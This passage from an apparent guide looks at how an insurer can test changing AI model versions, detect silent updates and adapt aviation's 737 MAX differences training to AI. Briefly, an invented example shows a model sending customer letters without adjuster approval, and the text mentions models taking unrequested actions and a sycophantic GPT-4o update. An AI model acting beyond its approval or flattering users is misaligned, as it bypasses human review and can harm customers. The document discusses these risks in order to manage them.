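The comparisons that need the most claims are also the ones where a wrong choice matters least. The office receives 800 routine claims a month, so it would need ten months of them to establish that its staff are one point more accurate than Model 2. By then the provider may have released several newer models. However, if a reasonable test can't show which is more accurate, the two are probably close enough for the office to choose on other grounds, such as staff time.

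That reasoning fails when one error can do great harm, because then even a tiny difference matters. Suppose a model passes 300 trials without paying a claim to a fraudster's account. A model that made this error 1% of the time would still have a 5% chance of passing them all (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The office can conclude only that the error rate is probably below about 1%, which could still mean eight such payments in a month of 800 routine claims. Showing that the rate is probably below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without an error, and showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000. Each new version would have to go through all of them again. For such errors, blocking the action or requiring a person's approval is better than relying on a test between releases.

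### Tests that stop working

Public benchmarks could save an organisation much of this work, but Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years. The best models then score so high that the benchmark can no longer separate them.

METR's time horizon shows how quickly this can happen. The horizon is how long a human expert takes on tasks that a model is predicted to complete half the time. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31. On 8 May, just over three months later, it added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

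A test must include tasks the model fails in order to put an upper limit on its ability. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that this limit was difficult to set for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. METR's estimate for the model was 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours.

METR replaced its capability measure again in November, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). The update included far longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). An organisation that used the old chart to plan its delegation would have had no reliable figure for the strongest models for about six months.

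Saturation is less of a problem for an office's own regression set. If Model 1 gets every case right, the set can't be used to show that Model 3 is better, but it would still reveal a fall in accuracy to 94%. A saturated set is therefore still useful for checking work already delegated, though not for finding new work to delegate. The two purposes need different cases, and the hardest should come mainly from work that staff still do.

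Test cases can also leak into a model's training data, in which case its score may reflect memory. Commey recommends keeping cases private, using material created after the model's training ended, and replacing cases that may have leaked. The office should also run the old version on each new case while that version is still available, or it won't be able to compare the two versions.

Results about the models also go out of date. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. These are OpenAI's own figures for its own work, but anyone who had used the March results to divide that work between people and agents would have badly underestimated the agents by October.

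The average was also a poor guide to particular jobs. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them and 25% of those that involved writing code for model-serving systems. Performance can vary even more between fields. In a January note, METR (2026) estimated that time horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and research tasks. A recent public score therefore cannot replace testing on the class of work in question.

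Field trials are even harder to keep current, because researchers have to recruit people and watch them work. In METR's 2025 experiment, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI. The experiment is still good evidence that people can misjudge how much a tool helps them, but it is weak evidence about whether developers should use AI now, because it tested none of the main models that OpenAI and Anthropic have released since. Each company released at least four between August 2025 and May 2026.

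### Detecting silent updates

Testers don't know when a silent update will happen, and repeating a full test every few hours soon becomes expensive. DailyBench, a project that tested five models four times a day, stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much cheaper way to detect that a model has changed. An API is the connection through which a program calls a model. A model writes one token at a time, first calculating a probability for every token it could write next. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. These carry more information than the chosen token because they can change even when the answer stays the same.

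The monitor sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply, with its log probabilities. An unchanged model returns slightly different numbers each time, partly because it processes other customers' requests alongside this one. The monitor therefore repeats the request and averages the results. If *a*ᵢ is the average log probability of token *i* in the earlier responses, *b*ᵢ the average in the later ones and *k* the number of tokens, it calculates

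*S* = (1/*k*) × Σ|*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|

For example, if a token's probability falls from 60% to 50%, its logarithm falls from −0.51 to −0.69, which adds 0.18 to the sum. To judge whether *S* is larger than chance would produce, the software repeatedly mixes all the responses, splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *S*. If random splits seldom give an *S* as large as the real one, the model or the system serving it has probably changed.

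Chauvin and colleagues compared this method with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open-weight models. One uses 100 multiple-choice algebra questions. The other, Gao, Liang and Guestrin's model equality testing, checks whether two APIs produce the same distribution of written responses to a set of prompts. In the table, a detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices.

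| Method | What it needs from the API | Detection score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | One token and its log probabilities | 0.92 | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 100 short answers | 0.88 | $332 |
| Model equality testing | Responses of 50 tokens to 25 prompts | 0.67 | $146 |

Log-probability tracking could detect a change in a model after a single step of fine-tuning. All three methods had trouble detecting fine-tuning done with a small adapter, which alters the model much less.

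The researchers then watched 189 endpoints (each a particular model at a particular provider) for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 of the 37 involved open-weight models. People who rent an open-weight model to avoid a provider's updates may therefore still see changes, because the company that serves the model can change how it runs.

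The count of 37 changes is uncertain. No provider confirmed a particular change, although one, Nebius, replied that it makes changes regularly. At least one of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the provider turned tokens into text. But the count also leaves out smaller changes, because the researchers filtered out small shifts by reporting a change only if *S* was above 1.0. An *S* of 1.0 roughly means that the tokens' probabilities had shifted by an average factor of 2.7.

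Many customers can't use the method because it needs log probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, returned them. A provider's restrictions can also interfere with the method. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

The monitor can also miss a change that affects only later tokens, such as a setting that makes answers end sooner. Intermittent faults are even harder to detect. When Anthropic's routing error affected 0.8% of requests, an hourly check would have encountered it about once every five days, and one odd response would barely change the average. A change in the harness, such as those that harmed Claude Code in 2026, might not affect the monitored API.

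An alarm doesn't show whether the change is good or bad for the office's claims. Chauvin and colleagues intend it to trigger a fuller investigation, which for the office means running the regression set. At the average rate they found, that would add about one run a year for each endpoint, which is manageable. An office whose provider doesn't return log probabilities has to rely on repeated small tests and checking a sample of real work.

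### Ways to test less

An organisation that pins a model version can skip several successors and test only those it might adopt. Its testing then has to keep pace with the provider's schedule for retiring models, which often gives customers a year or more, rather than with the seven weeks between leaders on Epoch AI's index. The organisation still has to watch for silent updates.

The organisation can also test only the work it delegates. For the insurer's first division, that would mean testing Model 2 on routine claims but not unusual ones. This is enough to protect the customers whose claims the model decides, but not to identify new work the model could do. A reasonable compromise is to test delegated work before adopting each new model and the rest once or twice a year.

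Reusing cases saves more, since the office can store the old version's marked answers and pay to mark only the new version's. But developers may adjust their prompts until the model does well on those particular cases. Testing on some cases that the developers never see would reveal this.

Staggered adoption, in which a new version first handles a small share of the work, suits organisations with a large volume of work. A tenth of Verint's traffic would supply more than 17,000 chats in a day, so only the time needed to mark them would slow the test. A tenth of the insurer's routine claims is only 80 a month. Even if the office knows from long experience that Model 1 gets 98% right, it needs roughly 150 claims to detect a fall to 94%. Collecting those would take almost two months, plus any delay for appeals. A small office should first test the new version on past claims, then use the staggered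 start mainly to catch broken formats and other obvious faults.

With these savings, testing can keep up for routine work that comes in large volumes, has answers that are easy to check, and does limited harm when it goes wrong. The insurer's routine claims mostly fit that description, provided the office has enough past claims with known outcomes.

Testing can't keep pace with releases when people have to judge long, open-ended projects. In one of METR's newer tasks, models designed AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff found none of the designs useful. If judging one such project takes a day, judging 780 takes a person more than three working years. An organisation can't repeat that for each new model, so it should delegate the parts it can check quickly and have a person review each finished project.

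## Whether aviation's method carries over to AI models

When a test shows that a new model behaves differently, someone still has to prepare the people who work with it. Aviation does this with differences training, but it is disputed whether the same method would work for AI models. The method's worst failure was the Boeing 737 MAX, which passed the FAA's tests, including a test of the differences course for its pilots. Two of the aircraft then crashed within five months of each other, killing all 346 people on board.

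### What MCAS did

The fullest official account is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it after collecting about 600,000 pages of records and conducting two dozen official interviews. They blame both Boeing and the FAA, though each has suggested that the certification followed the regulations.

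The MAX had larger engines than the previous 737s, the Next Generation (NG), and Boeing mounted them in a different position. As a result, the nose tended to rise too far in some conditions. Boeing therefore added software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that pushed the nose down automatically. The FAA's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes the purpose of MCAS as keeping the handling consistent with earlier 737s.

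MCAS relied on a single sensor that measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots had raised it. The MAX had a second sensor and an alert for when the two disagreed, but the alert didn't work on most of the fleet. The committee's staff found that Boeing knew this and kept delivering the aircraft.

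On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing 189 people. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing 157. Good Morning America reported that in both cases a faulty sensor caused MCAS to force the nose down repeatedly while the pilots struggled to climb. American accident investigators found that both crews also had to deal with several alarms at once.

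### How MCAS stayed out of the training

Boeing designed the MAX so that NG pilots would need only level B training, a computer course with no simulator. It had a commercial reason to avoid anything more. According to AirInsight, a December 2011 contract would have obliged Boeing to give Southwest Airlines a discount on its aircraft if the pilots needed simulator training.

In June 2013, Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS as part of speed trim, an existing 737 system, because presenting it as new could bring closer FAA scrutiny and more training. A Boeing employee whom the FAA had authorised to act on its behalf agreed. In 2016, Boeing expanded MCAS to work at low speeds. AirInsight reports that within hours of getting approval for the redesign, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the crew manual, and the FAA agreed.

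That July and August, the FAA's board tested whether the MAX handled enough like the NG and whether the differences course worked. The *Flight Standardization Board Report* (2020) records that the board found the course suitable. MCAS may have made the handling test easier to pass, since it was meant to make the MAX feel like the NG. But a test of handling with MCAS working properly couldn't show what pilots would do when it failed.

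Boeing expected pilots to cope with an MCAS malfunction, although most of them didn't know MCAS existed. Federal guidelines assume that a pilot will respond to this kind of fault within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to diagnose and respond to an MCAS activation, and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing didn't tell the FAA or airlines about this, and the rules didn't require it to. Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds* notes that Boeing didn't change the design or the training either.

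A computer course seemed sufficient because the aircraft handled alike, the documents left out the main new hazard, and Boeing had assumed that pilots would respond quickly. The five-level scale was not obviously at fault. If the differences tables had listed MCAS and its failure modes, MCAS could hardly have met the conditions for a bulletin, and a computer course would have been difficult to defend.

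### What the FAA required in 2020

After the first crash, the FAA still relied heavily on how the aircraft handled. In March 2019 its board tested revised flight-control software, again found that the MAX and NG handled alike, and then judged a further version of the software equivalent for training purposes. According to AVweb's *FAA Posts Updated MAX Training Requirements*, the FAA's next draft requirements included lessons on MCAS but no simulator training for it.

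Boeing dropped its opposition to simulator training in January 2020. The FAA's draft training requirements that October had five simulator scenarios (Aviation Week, *FAA Releases Proposed 737 MAX Training Requirements*, 2020). Under the draft, every pilot would have to see MCAS activate during a stall or an approach to a stall (AIN, 2020).

The final requirements, published in November 2020, covered much more than MCAS. In lessons, pilots had to learn how the revised system worked, how it could fail and what alerts they would see. In flight training, they practised recognising a runaway stabiliser, in which the surface that controls the aircraft's pitch keeps moving when it shouldn't, and reducing the force on the control column before switching off the electric motor. They also practised working out what to do when one fault sets off several alerts. At least every 36 months, they had to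 repeat an exercise on false readings of a high angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

The FAA's board evaluated the training course together with updated software and revised emergency checklists. It also identified three parts of the proposed checklist for unreliable airspeed that might need refining, according to the Federal Register (2020).

Some of the new training also applied to pilots who flew only the older NG. According to an FAA notice, the two generations have similar warning systems, air-data systems and stabiliser trim. Differences training is based on the assumption that pilots can already handle the base aircraft in an emergency, and the FAA evidently no longer wanted to assume this. An office should be equally careful about assuming that adjusters who have used an AI model for a year know how to catch its mistakes.

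### The later reforms

Congress passed a reform law in December 2020, and the FAA built the law's requirements into its 2025 circular on evaluating aircraft. The duty to tell the board about systems that act without a crew command includes their failure modes. It also explicitly extends to software that an aircraft needs to meet the handling rules, which is very close to a description of MCAS.

A manufacturer must also explain how long pilots would have before a fault worsened, and why it expects them to respond in time. If it rates a failure as less severe because it expects a pilot to step in, the board needs the information behind that expectation. A result like the test pilot's ten seconds should therefore reach the people who set the training. The circular also calls for any data behind a manufacturer's conclusion that a design change has no effect on pilots. Otherwise, a change judged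 harmless would never appear in the tables.

Under another reform, the circular has the board consider together all the changes made over a design's life. An aircraft like the MAX, the twelfth derivative of one first certified in 1967, could therefore need a separate type rating even if no single change called for one.

The rule about combined changes would probably not have exposed MCAS, because reviewers can't include a change that isn't listed. The disclosure rules address that failure more directly, but they still depend on an honest manufacturer and a regulator willing to challenge it. In a 2020 draft survey of the FAA's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much certification work to industry.

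### Which conditions hold for AI

Differences training depends on several things that aviation has and AI may lack, the first of which is a machine that stays fixed. The FAA's report on the 737 identifies the flight-control software in each evaluation by version number, such as P11.1 or P12.1.2. Version pinning offers something similar for an AI model, but the provider can still change the system that serves it. Only an organisation that runs an open-weight model itself can keep both the model and that system unchanged. Even then, the model may answer the same question differently each time, so a table of differences would have to describe tendencies, such as misreading one letter in five.

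Somebody also has to be able to list the differences. Engineers generally know which parts of an aircraft they have changed, but training can change a model's behaviour in ways nobody intended. An organisation can build a list by running the old and new models on the same cases and grouping those where the outputs differ. Suppose the new model fails on 60 cases that the old one got right, and 45 of them involve handwritten letters. The organisation can warn staff about those 45 with one row in a table. If the other 15 have nothing in common, staff can't be taught to recognise them, and the organisation has to rely on checking a sample of the work.

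This limits the method considerably. It suits changes that people can learn as a pattern, but Sheng and Lu's tests suggest that many regressions are hard to predict. After a differences course, a pilot knows most of what has changed, but an adjuster would know only the changes that somebody had found and described.

Testing with real users is easier to carry over to AI models. The FAA can set minimum training for a whole aircraft type because pilots everywhere take off, land and deal with engine failures. A single AI model may serve insurers, programmers and hospitals, so no single test could determine the right training for all of them. But the FAA sets only a minimum, which each airline adapts to its own fleet. An AI provider could publish the changes it has found in a new model, and each employer could test its own staff. An insurer might give a few experienced adjusters a day's work from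 the new model, with no training, and see which changes they handled correctly.

A duty to disclose depends partly on contracts and law. OpenAI has promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, but it could change that promise more easily than a legal duty. A large customer could ask for the same commitment in its contract. However, a maker can disclose only what it knows. Boeing had a worrying test result and did not disclose it. OpenAI, by contrast, had no launch test for flattery when it released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o, so a disclosure rule could have forced it to report little more than a few testers' unease. AI providers would need to test for changes in behaviour as well as report them.

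The last condition is that there are few enough variants to keep up with. The FAA tested the MAX differences course in July and August 2016, and the aircraft entered passenger service about nine months later, in May 2017. OpenAI released four main successors to GPT-5 in 259 days, or about eight and a half months. A process as slow as the FAA's would have finished with GPT-5.1 only after GPT-5.5 came out. An employer can reduce the number of variants by pinning one model version and training staff only when it switches to another, perhaps once a year.

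The choice of base matters when the office skips versions, as it does for aircraft. Suppose each of four successive models is right on 97% of the cases its predecessor got right. If none of them recovers a case that an earlier one lost, the fourth will be right on only 89% of the cases where staff had learned to trust the original (0.97⁴). A comparison with the provider's previous release would show only the latest 3% loss, so the office should compare the new model with the one its staff last trained on.

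None of the five conditions holds fully for a commercial model today. An employer can go much of the way toward meeting three of them by pinning a model version, listing the patterns it finds and testing its own staff. Pinning also reduces the number of variants. Disclosure depends on the provider, and scattered regressions would remain even if the provider disclosed everything it knew.

### A differences table for a new model

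The FAA developed its levels for pilots and aircraft, so applying them to AI is an analogy. The following example is invented, and no trial with office staff supports the levels in it. Suppose the insurer's office is replacing the model its adjusters last trained on, and its tests reveal three differences between the old model and the new one.

| Difference from the old model | Changes a procedure? | Training | Checking |
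|---|---|---|---|
| Gives its reasons before its decision instead of after it | No | A | A |
| Sends letters to customers without asking an adjuster first | Yes | D | D |
| Misreads 20% of handwritten medical letters, up from 2% | Yes | C | C |

The new output format needs only a bulletin, because adjusters will see the change the first time they open a claim, and nobody will be harmed if they forget the bulletin. But if a program reads the output, the office has to test that program before the switch, and training the staff won't help.

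Some format changes would need a higher level. Suppose the figure at the top of the page changes from the amount payable to the amount claimed. An adjuster could approve it out of habit, much as a pilot could mistake a speed indicator for the glide path indicator if it were in that indicator's usual place. The office should then give adjusters at least a short lesson and a test.

Acting without asking gets the highest level in the table because it resembles MCAS most closely. The old model drafted a letter and waited, and adjusters may have used that pause to catch its mistakes. The new one may send a customer a wrong refusal before anybody has read it. A computer lesson would tell adjusters about the change, but they also have to notice a letter going out while they are busy with other claims, stop further letters and correct the first. They can practise this at normal speed in a copy of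 the claims system with no real customers. The check should use the same conditions, with no warning of when the model will act.

Removing this difference would be better still. If the claims system blocks any letter that an adjuster hasn't approved, staff need only a short lesson on the new approval step, and the row falls to B for training and A for checking. Captain Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, made the same argument to Congress about the MAX, saying that manufacturers should design hidden traps out of aircraft before relying on pilots to overcome them.

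The lost skill needs practice, but not at normal working speed. A bulletin isn't enough, because a misreading can look as convincing as a correct summary. Adjusters have to compare the model's summary with the letter itself, and some may not have read many such letters since the old model took over. They can practise on past letters with known contents. The office could instead give the whole job of reading these letters back to the staff, who would still need practice, but in reading the letters rather than in checking the model.

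For the check, the office could mix ten misread letters with ten correctly read ones and ask each adjuster to find at least nine of the errors without rejecting many correct summaries. An adjuster who normally catches 95% of misreadings would find nine or more 91% of the time, while one who catches only 60% would do so about 5% of the time. Twenty letters are therefore enough to identify people who need more practice, but not to rank the good ones.

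The two highest levels in the table are both D, so the whole move from the old model to the new one is rated D. But the FAA's instruction to consider changes together also applies, because the new model can misread a doctor's letter and then refuse the claim on that basis without human input. An adjuster who has practised on the two problems separately may still be unprepared for them together, so the final exercise should include a claim with both.

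Going back to the old model would need less training. The format would again be obvious, and adjusters who kept checking handwritten letters would waste only a little time. But they might forget that the old model waits for approval, and leave letters unsent. A short lesson should be enough, so the return would rate B for training and A for checking. The office should work this out before the switch, because it may have to go back quickly.

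The total staff time depends mainly on how many people use the model. If the course and checks take three hours, ten adjusters need 30 hours for each release, or 150 hours a year with five releases. A company with 5,000 employees doing the same work would need 75,000 hours a year. Updating the model only once a year could cut that to 15,000 if the course stayed the same length, but a bigger change would probably need a longer course.

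### Release notes and differences tables

Release notes mostly describe general improvements, as Chishti and colleagues point out, and a provider writes them for all its customers, so an adjuster can't learn from them what to do differently. A differences table describes changes from the machine the reader already knows. Two rows of the invented table describe something worse or riskier. Staff need to know about such changes, and a note about improvements is least likely to include them.

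Developers also publish system cards, longer documents that describe a model's test results and safety measures. These can be very useful to the person who writes the table, especially when they compare a model with its predecessor. That person might learn from a card that the model sometimes takes actions nobody requested, but somebody at the insurer would still have to find out whether it does this with customers' letters and decide how to prepare the staff.

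Some of the providers' technical guidance is closer to a row in a differences table. For example, Anthropic warns that its newer models return an error if a developer changes any of three settings for randomness, so developers can tell which code they have to fix. This kind of warning is easier to write than one about behaviour, because Anthropic's engineers chose the change and can state exactly what it is.

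The FAA also keeps a better history. A draft template attached to the FAA's *Revisions to the Flight Standardization Board Report Template* (2019) calls for a new paragraph on who did what, when and how each time the board evaluates revised software. Earlier paragraphs stay in the report, so a reader of the 737 report can follow the evaluations from 2016 to 2020, including the ones that now look inadequate. An AI provider could keep a similar record for each model name, with an entry for every change to the model or its standing instructions.

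Even a good first table will miss some changes. The FAA revises its requirements when experience in service shows it needs to, and its circular includes a form for reporting errors in a board's report. The insurer could similarly keep a shared list where adjusters record anything odd about the new model. Somebody would need to test each suspicion on past claims before adding a row to the table, since people often report changes that never happened.
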